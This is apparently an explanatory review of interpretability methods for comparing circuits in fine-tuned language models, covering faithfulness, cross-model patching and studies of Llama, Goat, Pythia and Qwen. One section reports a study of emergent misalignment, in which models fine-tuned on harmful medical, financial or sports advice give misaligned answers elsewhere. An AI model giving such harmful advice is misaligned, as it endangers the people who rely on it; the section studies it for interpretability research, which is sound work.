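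A low score also doesn't always mean that two circuits are incompatible. On low-number prompts, Llama instruct's own low-number circuit recovered only 0.408, while its high-number circuit recovered 0.807. Rankings at this size are evidently unreliable, and a curve over several sizes is safer than one value.

However, averaging over circuit sizes can hide failures in small circuits. The same study calculated the area under each faithfulness curve from 0% to 100% of the connections, and circuits from the other version scored 0.903 to 0.985, about the same as the models' own circuits. But circuits with up to 5% of the connections can contribute at most 0.05 to this area, so it mostly reflects much larger circuits. Random circuits scored about 0.25 in most cases, which is the area if faithfulness stays at zero until half of the connections are included and then rises linearly to 1.

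Circuit transfer tests whether the circuit found in model A also works in model B. If it does, the low overlap probably arose because the circuit searches selected different parts that can do the same job. If it doesn't, the parts A relies on aren't enough in B. Reorganisation and a different mechanism would explain that failure equally well, so circuit transfer can't separate them.

### Which outputs should stay clean?

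Transfer scores also depend on which later components receive a selected component's clean output. Suppose A's circuit contains a connection from an early head to one later head. In edge-level evaluation, only that later head receives the early head's clean output, and the rest receive its corrupted output. In source-level evaluation, every later component receives the clean output. If B sends the information through a different later head, A's circuit fails the edge-level test in B but may pass the source-level one.

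*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared edge-level and source-level evaluation in five Pythia models, using the connections shared by circuits from all its conditions. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% with edge-level evaluation and from 51% to 99% with source-level evaluation. Source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

Source-level evaluation can help if the researcher reports both scores. If a circuit passes only the source-level test, B may use the same heads with different connections. But the researcher also needs to score the random circuits at source level. A random 5% of the connections in a large model includes at least one from almost every component, so source-level evaluation of even a random circuit would leave most of the model intact.

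### Disabling the features that the models don't share

In the fourth test, the researcher disables the features found only in A's circuit and, in a separate run, an equal number of random features from the same layers with similar activations. If disabling the random features lowers A's logit difference by 0.2 and disabling the unshared ones lowers it by 0.3, the low overlap mostly reflects features that hardly matter. If disabling the unshared ones lowers it by 3, A depends on them.

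If some features appear only in model A's circuit, disabling them in model B shows whether B needs them too, provided that one dictionary fits both models or the features match well. If B needs them, the extraction method missed them in B. The researcher then repeats the procedure with the features found only in B's circuit.

Measuring an intermediate step as well as the answer helps show what the unshared features do. If disabling the unshared features in A and in B weakens each model's representation of Texas, both sets contribute to the same step, which favours reorganisation. If disabling B's unshared features affects "Austin" but not the representation of Texas, they may belong to a direct link that bypasses this step.

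Researchers should disable features in groups as well as singly, because backup parts can make an important feature look useless when it is disabled alone. They can also start with only the shared features intact and measure how much of the behaviour returns when they add the unshared ones, as the study of word frequency did with connections.

Feature ablation also can't remove computation that the dictionary doesn't capture. If identifying Texas happens partly in B's error nodes, ablating B's features may have little effect even though B performs that step.

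### Copying an activation from one model into the other

Cross-model patching, the fifth test, shows whether one model can use the other's internal representation. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a version in which a base model and a specialised model receive the same prompt, and the researcher copies the specialised model's activation into the base model. This works well when the models behave differently, because the patch can then change the output.

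However, A and B both answer "Austin", so copying A's activation into B on the Dallas prompt would probably leave the answer unchanged whether or not B can use it. A more informative test is to run A on the Oakland prompt and B on the Dallas prompt, then copy the activation that should represent California from A into B. If B switches to "Sacramento", its later layers can use A's representation of the state.

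This is feasible because A and B started from the same weights. Two networks trained from different random weights can represent the same information along unrelated directions, or with their neurons in a different order. Fine-tuning usually changes the inherited directions much less than this, so a vector that represents California in A has a good chance of representing it in B.

The researcher still has to check this. Copying B's activation back into B must leave its output unchanged, but that tests only the code. To test the alignment, the researcher can run both models on the same texts and find the rotation that best maps A's activations onto B's:

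$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert H_A R - H_B \rVert^2.$$

Matching rows of $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold the two models' activations for the same token, after subtracting the average. The researcher fits the rotation $R$ between them on half of the texts, which is called a Procrustes fit, then repeats the patching on the other half with and without the rotation. If the results barely change, an overall rotation between the two spaces can't explain them. A few important directions could still have moved, because they would have little effect on a fit to whole activations.

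Patching results also depend on which token positions are patched. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 a text followed by further tokens, then copied activations between the versions at 12 layers. Copying activations at the text's positions didn't transfer the difference between the versions at any of these layers, but copying activations after the text did from layer 12 onward. At layer 12, this moved the base model's score from −0.12 to −0.50, the same as the fine-tuned model's. A researcher who patched only the text might have concluded that the models didn't differ.

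Patched activations can also be unnatural. In another comparison from that study, activations from the fine-tuned model moved the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. The patch therefore changed the score by more than the whole difference between the two models. Patching in both directions and copying activations on unrelated tasks, such as addition, can help detect such effects. If the patch also harms addition, a wrong answer about Dallas is weak evidence of how B finds capitals.

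### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used cross-model patching to test how much the changes in a fine-tuned model's late layers depend on the changes in its early layers. The method, first-divergence cross-patching, runs a base model and its fine-tuned version from the same prompt until their top next tokens first differ. At that point, $Y$ is the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token.

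Zhou then splits both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. With $U$ for the activations that the early layers produce and $L$ for the late layers, the effects of replacing the late layers are

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}}),$$
$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{base}}).$$

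The difference $\Delta_{\text{tuned}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$ is the interaction. A value near zero means the new late layers have about the same effect after either model's early layers. A positive value means they have more effect after the early layers they were trained with.

Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety. The split between early and late layers came about 60% of the way through each model. Replacing the late layers raised $Y$ by an average of 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model and 2.44 when they came from the instruction-tuned model. The interaction, which is the difference between these two increases, was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 1.76) and ranged from 1.25 to 2.53 across the pairs. The instruction-tuned model's token became the top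 prediction in 22.3% of cases with base early layers and 51.3% with tuned ones.

Poor alignment between the models doesn't seem to explain the interaction, which was 1.609 before a Procrustes rotation and 1.615 after it. The interaction also stayed positive for every split from 40% of the depth to the last layer, where it fell to 0.34. At randomly chosen later disagreements, it was 56% as large as at the first one, so measuring at the first disagreement overstates the effect's typical size.

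Across seven published fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 on a common set of prompts. On maths prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version trained on mathematics, raised $Y$ by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own early layers. A large change in late layers can therefore work without the matching early layers. Further training on code or biomedical text gave interactions close to zero on the common prompts, so additional training alone doesn't produce a large interaction.

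These versions differed in data and training methods, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Pairs of LoRA fine-tunes learned to give identical responses in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions for the format, while the other received meaningless codes such as "::DAX::". All the models followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The interaction was higher with codes for all three random seeds on each model, by an average of 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B.

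The experiment shows that identical target responses don't determine how a model divides the work between early and late layers. But the paired models gave these responses to different prompts, and a model has to learn what a code means before it can follow it, so the pairs don't match in the sense that A and B do. The size of the effect also varied widely between seeds, from 3.05 to 9.50 on Qwen. The interaction doesn't identify any steps, so a difference could reflect either reorganisation or a new mechanism.

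First divergence also selects places where two models disagree, but A and B agree about Dallas. To combine one model's early layers with the other's late layers, a researcher would therefore have to choose the two answers in advance, such as "Austin" and "Sacramento". If A's early layers and B's late layers together still give the right capital for many cities, the two models probably use similar representations for the information passed to the late layers.

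### Changing Texas to California in both models

The sixth test uses each model's own features to change its internal representation of the state from Texas to California. If both models then answer "Sacramento", and give the right capital when many other states are substituted, they probably both use the state to find the answer.

The rescaled logit difference is a useful graded score because a switch can be partial. But a patch that makes both answers equally unlikely can still score 0.5. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, excludes patches that destroy the prediction by counting a switch only if the two candidate answers keep a combined probability of at least 0.30. The same condition would be sensible for the graded score.

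If B keeps answering "Austin", the intervention may have missed B's Texas features. The researcher can check this by repeating the intervention while asking which state Dallas is in. If B says California but still gives "Austin" as the capital, B represents the state but doesn't seem to use that representation to name the capital. This is strong evidence against the two-step route, provided that the intervention reaches the same representation in both prompts.

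B may also have a working two-step route alongside a stronger shortcut. One way to check is to disable the features that seem to carry the shortcut and repeat the change. If B then answers "Sacramento", it can still take the two steps, although it relies on them less than A does.

One failed swap isn't enough to show a difference, because such interventions often fail even within a single model, as they did in Birardi and Paulo's experiments. The researcher should compare success rates over many pairs of states and choose the intervention strength on separate prompts. Otherwise, a difference between A and B may only show that the chosen strength happened to suit A better.

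### A pair that ought to look different

If none of these tests finds a different mechanism, they may not be sensitive enough. To check this, the researcher runs a seventh test, a positive control, which applies the same procedure to two models whose mechanisms are known to differ.

In the capitals example, a researcher could invent towns, states and capitals and fine-tune the base model on them in two ways. One version learns each town's state and each state's capital, while the other learns only which capital goes with each town. Both can then answer the same questions, but only the first has the information for a two-step route. The researcher has to test separately whether the first version combines the two facts, because a model that has learned both may still fail to do so.

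*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a control with two clearly different rules, one for copying and one for recall from memory. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on new samples for the same rule, but only 57.7% accurate on the other rule. The score compared the two rules' answers with each other, so guessing would give about 50%. A control with a subtler difference would be harder to build but would show more about what the tests can miss.

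### Explaining the change itself

All these tests compare A and B as finished models. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong starting point when training has changed a model's behaviour. They want explanations to account for a measured change in behaviour and to cover the earlier model, the later model and the training between them. Their ten requirements include using the same measurements for both models, ruling out generic effects of training, and testing causes by intervention.

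They illustrate the proposal with a small Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, which made it recommend urgent care less often. For comparison, they trained a "placebo" version on correct advice with the same LoRA settings, and its rate of recommending urgent care didn't change significantly. They also trained one SAE on activations from the original and harmful versions. Of the 20 features that had changed most, eight had become less active. None of these eight was among the harmful version's 20 most active features, so an explanation based only on those 20 would have missed them.

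Ciaperoni and colleagues then copied activations from the original model into the harmful version at the third-to-last layer. On 93 urgent prompts, this raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, while patching an early layer had no significant effect. Copying activations the other way lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. These controls make an accidental effect less likely. But an activation so close to the output contains the results of nearly all earlier layers, so the experiment shows that the difference is present by that layer without showing that the layer produces it.

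The proposal doesn't apply directly to A and B, because it requires a change in behaviour and these two models behave alike. One could explain the change from the base model to each, but would then have to compare two explanations again. The placebo is easier to adopt. Fine-tuning the base model on unrelated data, with the same settings and amount of training, would show how much training alone reduces overlap.

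### Reading the results together

No single test is enough to establish reorganisation, since it requires evidence both that the parts differ and that the steps don't.

| Results | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A and B overlap about as much as repeated extractions from one model | No evidence that their circuits differ | Whether repeated extractions agree better than chance |
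| Overlap is low, but A's circuit works in B about as well as B's own | The searches selected different parts that can do the same job | Edge-level faithfulness at several circuit sizes |
| A's circuit works in B only with source-level evaluation | The same components may have different connections | Whether random circuits also pass |
| Each model depends on its own unshared features, and both answer "Sacramento" after the state changes | Reorganisation | Whether the changed activation represents the state or already the capital |
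| B can name a town's state and that state's capital but can't combine them, while A can | B probably relies on direct links | Other wordings of the question |
| After the change, B names California as the state but still answers "Austin" | A different mechanism for this prompt | Whether a shortcut hides a working two-step route |
| After the change, B still names Texas as the state | No conclusion, because the intervention failed | Other features, layers and positions |
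| The tests also find no difference in the positive control | No conclusion about A and B | More sensitive tests or smaller units |

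## What have comparisons of fine-tuned models found?

Researchers have run some of these tests on real fine-tuned models, but rarely more than two or three on the same pair. Most studies compare a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, so the two usually differ in behaviour as well as in weights. Fewer studies compare two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, like A and B.

### The same heads in four models

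Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it keep track of objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct answer is "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

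The researchers found a circuit in Llama-7B by path patching, which patches one connection at a time and follows the strongest effects back from the output. They started with 90 attention heads, counting a head separately at each token position, and removed those that contributed little, which left 72. They then kept the same 72 heads in each model, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and measured accuracy. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

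| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | The same arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits with the same number of heads scored at most 0.01. In Goat and FLoat, the 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so the same heads perform the task better after training on arithmetic. However, the researchers left every MLP block intact in these tests, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning changed what those blocks compute.

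Prakash and colleagues also tested what the heads do. Five heads seem to read the text around the earlier mention of the box. Another 20 detect the right object's position in the list, seven carry this position to the end of the prompt, and 40 use it to find the object and copy it into the answer. The models therefore rely mainly on an object's position in the list.

To check this, the researchers patched in activations from a second prompt with other boxes and objects. If the second prompt asks about its first box, heads that carry information about position should make the model name the first object in the original prompt. The heads had the same roles in all four models, although those that copy the object worked better after fine-tuning. The role of the first five heads was unclear because none of the tests affected them much. Even so, these results are evidence that the models use the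 same steps as well as the same heads, which faithfulness alone can't show.

The researchers then used cross-model patching to find out why Goat and FLoat are more accurate. They gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying outputs from the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Copying those from the heads that carry its position gave a smaller but substantial improvement.

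The larger effect is not very surprising, because the output of the heads that fetch the object already contains the fine-tuned model's choice. Copying it therefore also copies the benefit of any improvement in earlier layers. The result for the position heads is more informative, because Llama-7B's own later heads still had to use the copied information to find the object.

### What separate searches found

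Prakash and colleagues also extracted new circuits from Goat and FLoat, each with 175 heads. Of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit, 54 appeared with the same role in Goat's circuit and 54 in FLoat's. Both comparisons give a $J$ of 54/193, or 0.28. The circuits differ so much in size that $J$ could not have exceeded 0.41. One could not infer from the 0.28 alone that Llama-7B's circuit provides nearly 90% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

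The paper describes the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the smaller one, but a quarter of the heads in Llama-7B's circuit are missing from each larger circuit, including 13 of the 40 that fetch the object. Its conclusion that fine-tuning added components also needs some qualification, because the circuits' sizes depended partly on the researchers' choices. They began with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each fine-tuned model, having noted that path patching gives no clear cut-off.

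The heads in Goat's circuit already worked well in Llama-7B. With only those 175 heads active, Llama-7B's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. The researchers suspect that some of the other heads make the right answer less likely. If so, arithmetic training may have improved the balance between heads that already affected the answer, as well as giving others a role.

Goat and FLoat are the closest published pair to A and B. They have the same base model, training data and accuracy, and differ mainly in training method. Their published lists of heads share 113 of 175 within the same groups, which gives a $J$ of 0.48. Choosing heads at random from the layers each group occupies would give about 0.06.

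The circuits also work almost equally well in both models. Goat's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96 in FLoat, compared with 1.00 for FLoat's own. FLoat's circuit scores 0.93 in Goat, compared with 0.99 for Goat's own. Two fine-tuned versions can therefore differ in a third of their selected heads even though either set of heads is enough for both models. The study doesn't report whether Goat and FLoat make the same mistakes, or how much two circuits extracted from the same model would overlap. Without that overlap figure, we can't tell how much of the difference between Goat's and FLoat's circuits is noise.

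### When the base model does badly

Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose arithmetic tasks that the base model usually got wrong, then trained it on them. LoRA fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 46.9% to 97.4% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, and from 15.7% to 92.7% on continuing number sequences.

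The researchers extracted a circuit at the start and at ten checkpoints during training, each time keeping the top 5% of edges by EAP-IG score. All the circuits were at least 70% faithful, even when the model got most problems wrong. This is possible because faithfulness measures how closely a circuit matches the model it came from, whether or not that model is right.

To measure how much the circuits changed, they calculated

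$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \frac{c_t}{S_0} \times 100\%,$$

where $c_t$ is the number of edges that enter or leave the circuit between checkpoints $t$ and $t+1$, $S_0$ is the number of edges at the start, and $n$ is the number of intervals. They did the same for nodes, which are attention heads and MLP blocks. On three tasks, the rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes.

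Edges also changed more than nodes when the researchers trained all the weights, used two alternatives to LoRA, or switched to the larger models GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Most edge changes were in the middle layers, and they became rarer as accuracy improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by changing the connections between existing components.

Edges change more than nodes partly because of how circuits are defined. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one edge. If a head has five edges in the circuit and training replaces four of them, that counts as eight edge changes (four removals and four additions), but the list of nodes stays the same. The formula also adds up changes at every interval, so an edge that drops out and later returns counts twice. The rate can therefore be high even when the first and last circuits are similar.

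The researchers tested how stable the circuits were by altering some of the prompts, and found that circuits from trained models were more stable than those from a random network. But they didn't compare how much the circuits changed during training with how much they changed when the prompts were altered, so some of the changes during training may be noise. They also tested each circuit only at its own checkpoint. If the circuit from before training still worked well in the trained model, the case for a new mechanism would be much weaker.

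They offer some evidence that edge changes help identify layers worth training. They gave larger LoRA corrections to the five layers with the most edge changes and compared this with choosing five layers at random. For addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with random ones. However, the chosen layers also had their own learning rates, and it is unclear from the published settings whether the random layers had the same ones. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the model takes different steps.

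### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with that of Prakash and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning improves an existing mechanism. Both conclusions could be right for the models concerned, and the tasks may explain the difference. Goat and FLoat were never trained on boxes and objects, and their base model could already solve most of the prompts. Pythia was trained directly on problems it had mostly got wrong before, so it had less of a working mechanism to preserve.

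The studies also counted different parts, heads in one case and edges in the other. The cut-off matters too. A circuit limited to 5% of the edges can't grow, so edges that training adds appear to replace old ones. Suppose a circuit's 100 edges keep their old scores and training raises 50 other edges above them. If the circuit is limited to 100 edges, it must drop 50 of the old ones, and $J$ between the old and new circuits is 50/150, or 0.33. If it can grow to 150 edges, it keeps all the old ones and $J$ is 100/150, or 0.67.

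The findings disagree less when we compare them on the same measure. Llama-7B and Goat have an overlap of only 0.28, so their circuits also look quite different as lists of components. Prakash and colleagues tested the original circuit in the fine-tuned models and checked what its heads did, and from this they concluded that the mechanism had survived fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published the same tests for the arithmetic models.

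### Similar overlap, different transfer

People's numerical estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Language models show this anchoring effect too. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* used it to test whether circuits transfer between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The edge overlap of 0.47 to 0.49 between versions was well above chance, since random circuits with the same mix of connection types would overlap by about 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. The layer profiles also stayed broadly the same after instruction tuning, and they differed more between the two families than between versions of one model. In Qwen, influence was highest in the middle and late layers, while in Llama it came mostly from earlier layers and fell sharply after the middle.

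Despite these similarities, transfer between versions sometimes failed, as when faithfulness in the Qwen base model fell from 0.917 to 0.291 on low-number prompts.

The study also compared circuits for low and high numbers within each model. Their overlap was 0.49 to 0.55, only slightly higher than the overlap between versions, and their layer profiles were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99. Transfer between low and high numbers was mostly good, with averages of 0.72 to 0.99 with scores capped at 1.

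The table lists some of these results alongside those for Goat and FLoat. The scores for heads are ratios of accuracies with all MLP blocks intact, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores for edges.

| Circuit found in | Tested in | Parts | $J$ | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Goat-7B | Heads | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Goat-7B | FLoat-7B | Heads | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen base, high numbers | Qwen base, low numbers | Edges | 0.52 | 0.99 |
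| Qwen instruct, low numbers | Qwen instruct, high numbers | Edges | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 instruct, high numbers | Llama-3.1 base, high numbers | Edges | 0.47–0.49 | 1.00 |
| Qwen instruct, low numbers | Qwen base, low numbers | Edges | 0.47–0.49 | 0.29 |

In the four rows for edges, overlap is close to one half, but faithfulness ranges from 0.29 to 1.00. In the fourth, transfer fails even within a single model, so a failure between versions isn't necessarily due to fine-tuning.

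The instruction-tuned Qwen's low-number circuit scored 0.291 on the base model's low-number prompts, but its high-number circuit scored 0.777 on the same prompts. In all four models, the other version's high-number circuit came closer to fully recovering the low-number effect than that version's low-number circuit did. This would be odd if instruction tuning had simply moved the effect to other edges. The low-number rankings may be less reliable, perhaps because low numbers had a weaker effect on the models.

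A weak effect can also distort the scores. The faithfulness score is calculated by dividing by the change in logit difference that the irrelevant number causes. For low numbers, this change was only 0.12 in the Llama base model, so an error of 0.05 would alter the score by about 0.4. The change was 1.28 in the Qwen base model, too large for such small errors to explain a score of 0.291.

The versions also behave differently. After instruction tuning, the shift in Qwen's logit difference caused by low numbers rose from 1.28 to 3.69, and the shift caused by high numbers rose from 2.29 to 7.10. In Llama, these shifts rose from 0.12 to 0.78 and from 0.31 to 1.41. The results therefore can't show how much overlap to expect between versions that are equally prone to anchoring.

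It isn't clear whether instruction tuning strengthened the effect of high numbers on Llama. After tuning, high numbers changed the gap between the logits of the right answer and the irrelevant number more, but they moved the model's average estimate less, by 2.3% of the range of answers instead of 4.2%. Across questions, the correlation between these two measures of anchoring fell from 0.75 in the base model to 0.18 in the instruction-tuned one. The circuit in the instruction-tuned model may therefore explain the logit gap better than the bias in the model's estimates.

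### Three models that give harmful advice

Training a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026). On 168 prompts outside these fields, a language model judged 27% to 35% of answers to be both misaligned and coherent, depending on the version. The three versions behave similarly but not identically.

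Misalignment appears over a whole answer, so no single token can serve as the target. For each version, the researchers instead calculated a direction associated with misalignment by taking the average activation over misaligned answers to 50 prompts and subtracting the average over aligned answers to the same prompts. They then copied one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned version into the original model and measured how far each copied head turned the activation at layer 23 towards that direction.

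Of the 368 heads the researchers tested, three were in the top five for every version: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18. Any two versions share only these three, so their $J$ is 3/7, or 0.43. Random sets of five would overlap by less than 0.01, or by about 0.03 if they came only from the layers that contain the top heads. With the top ten heads, the overlap rises to 0.54. Some of this overlap may arise because the researchers used the same answers, all written by the medical version, to find the direction in all three versions.

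Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the heads affect behaviour by replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model while that version wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Version | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
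|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained at least as coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the effect was clearly larger than for random heads in all three versions. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the three shared heads, because each set of five also included two heads that weren't common to all the versions.

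In a second test, the researchers copied the outputs of only the shared heads from one fine-tuned version into another and measured how much this changed the second version's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. A score of 0 means the copied outputs had the same effect as the original model's, and 1 means they had the same effect as the second version's own. Average scores ranged from 0.59, for medical outputs in the financial version, to 1.19, for sports outputs in the medical version.

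The versions can therefore largely use each other's head outputs. This test used fixed answers from the same nine prompts, and the scores are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.81 for the lowest average. A head's output also depends on everything in earlier layers, so the transplant doesn't show that the heads perform the same calculation.

The study didn't transplant any of the unshared heads, although these matter most for interpreting low overlap. For example, head 13 of layer 19 is in the top five only for the financial version. If the medical version's output from that head worked just as well in the financial version, the head's absence from the medical top five would mean little. If the transplanted output had no effect, the head would probably do something specific to the financial version.

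### Training a model to use a smaller circuit

Overlap can also be low because training changes the size of a circuit. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trained models to use smaller circuits. The procedure ranks a model's edges by EAP-IG score and removes up to 30% of them, starting with the weakest. It then trains a LoRA correction so that the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities.

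If task accuracy falls by more than five percentage points, or general text prediction worsens by more than 5%, the procedure undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. Otherwise it ranks the remaining edges again and continues.

Senthil Kumar tested eight models with up to 4 billion parameters on four tasks, including subject–verb agreement and picking the right name in a short narrative. In 30 of the 32 model and task combinations, the final circuit after training was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model at a similar accuracy. The original circuits were on average 8.1 times as large as the final ones, and up to 316 times as large. Running the same search without changing the weights produced circuits 7.4 times as large as the final ones on average, so the training caused most of the reduction.

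In the median run, the condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test examples. The EAP-IG circuit from the original model typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of the edges in a random set of the same size. If one circuit contains all of another and is 8.1 times as large, $J$ is 1/8.1, or 0.12. A researcher could mistake this low overlap for a different mechanism, although the answers are nearly the same and every edge in the smaller circuit was already important in the original model.

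Circuits that share edges may still compute differently, because training changed the weights. The best evidence on this comes from the name task in GPT-2 small, for which Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) described the roles of 26 heads. A circuit from the original model had 61 heads, including 25 of these, while the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of them. The condensed circuit kept all three heads that normally copy the name and dropped three of the eight that serve mainly as backups.

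Senthil Kumar then intervened on the information that, according to this description, later heads use to determine which name to avoid. The answer changed as predicted in 93.0% of cases with the condensed circuit and 64.5% with the original model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the described algorithm more closely than the original model does. This looks like reorganisation, in which training strengthens one route and reduces the model's reliance on others.

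Condensed circuits also seem to have fewer interchangeable parts. When Senthil Kumar replaced each head that feeds the output with another from the same layer, median accuracy fell by 62 percentage points. Condensing A and B before comparing them might therefore make their circuits vary less from one search to the next. But the comparison would then describe the condensed models, and condensing might have removed a difference between the originals.

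Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks also produced circuits about half as large as those in the original models, so $J$ can be at most about 0.5. Goat and FLoat had larger circuits than their base model, so fine-tuning can apparently either shrink or enlarge a circuit.

Having fewer edges may also make the computation look simpler than it is. The edge count leaves out what happens inside each head and MLP block, and training could have moved some of the computation there. The condensed models were also slightly worse at general text prediction. Their perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose by a median of 9% on text that the procedure hadn't used.

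### What is missing for features

All of this evidence concerns heads and edges. No published study seems to measure the Jaccard overlap of transcoder features between two fine-tuned versions and also test whether each version's circuit works in the other. Galichin and colleagues came close with their study of refusal features, but they used SAEs and compared a chat model with a base model that doesn't refuse.

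The overlap values for heads and edges are a poor guide to feature overlap, because features, unlike heads, have to be matched across models. The overlap of 0.48 between Goat and FLoat therefore doesn't mean that a feature overlap of 0.2 would be unusually low.

Goat and FLoat would be a good pair to study first, because they are equally accurate and each model's circuit of attention heads also works in the other. If their features overlapped much less than their heads, likely causes would include poor matching between the dictionaries and changes inside the MLP blocks, which the tests on heads left intact.
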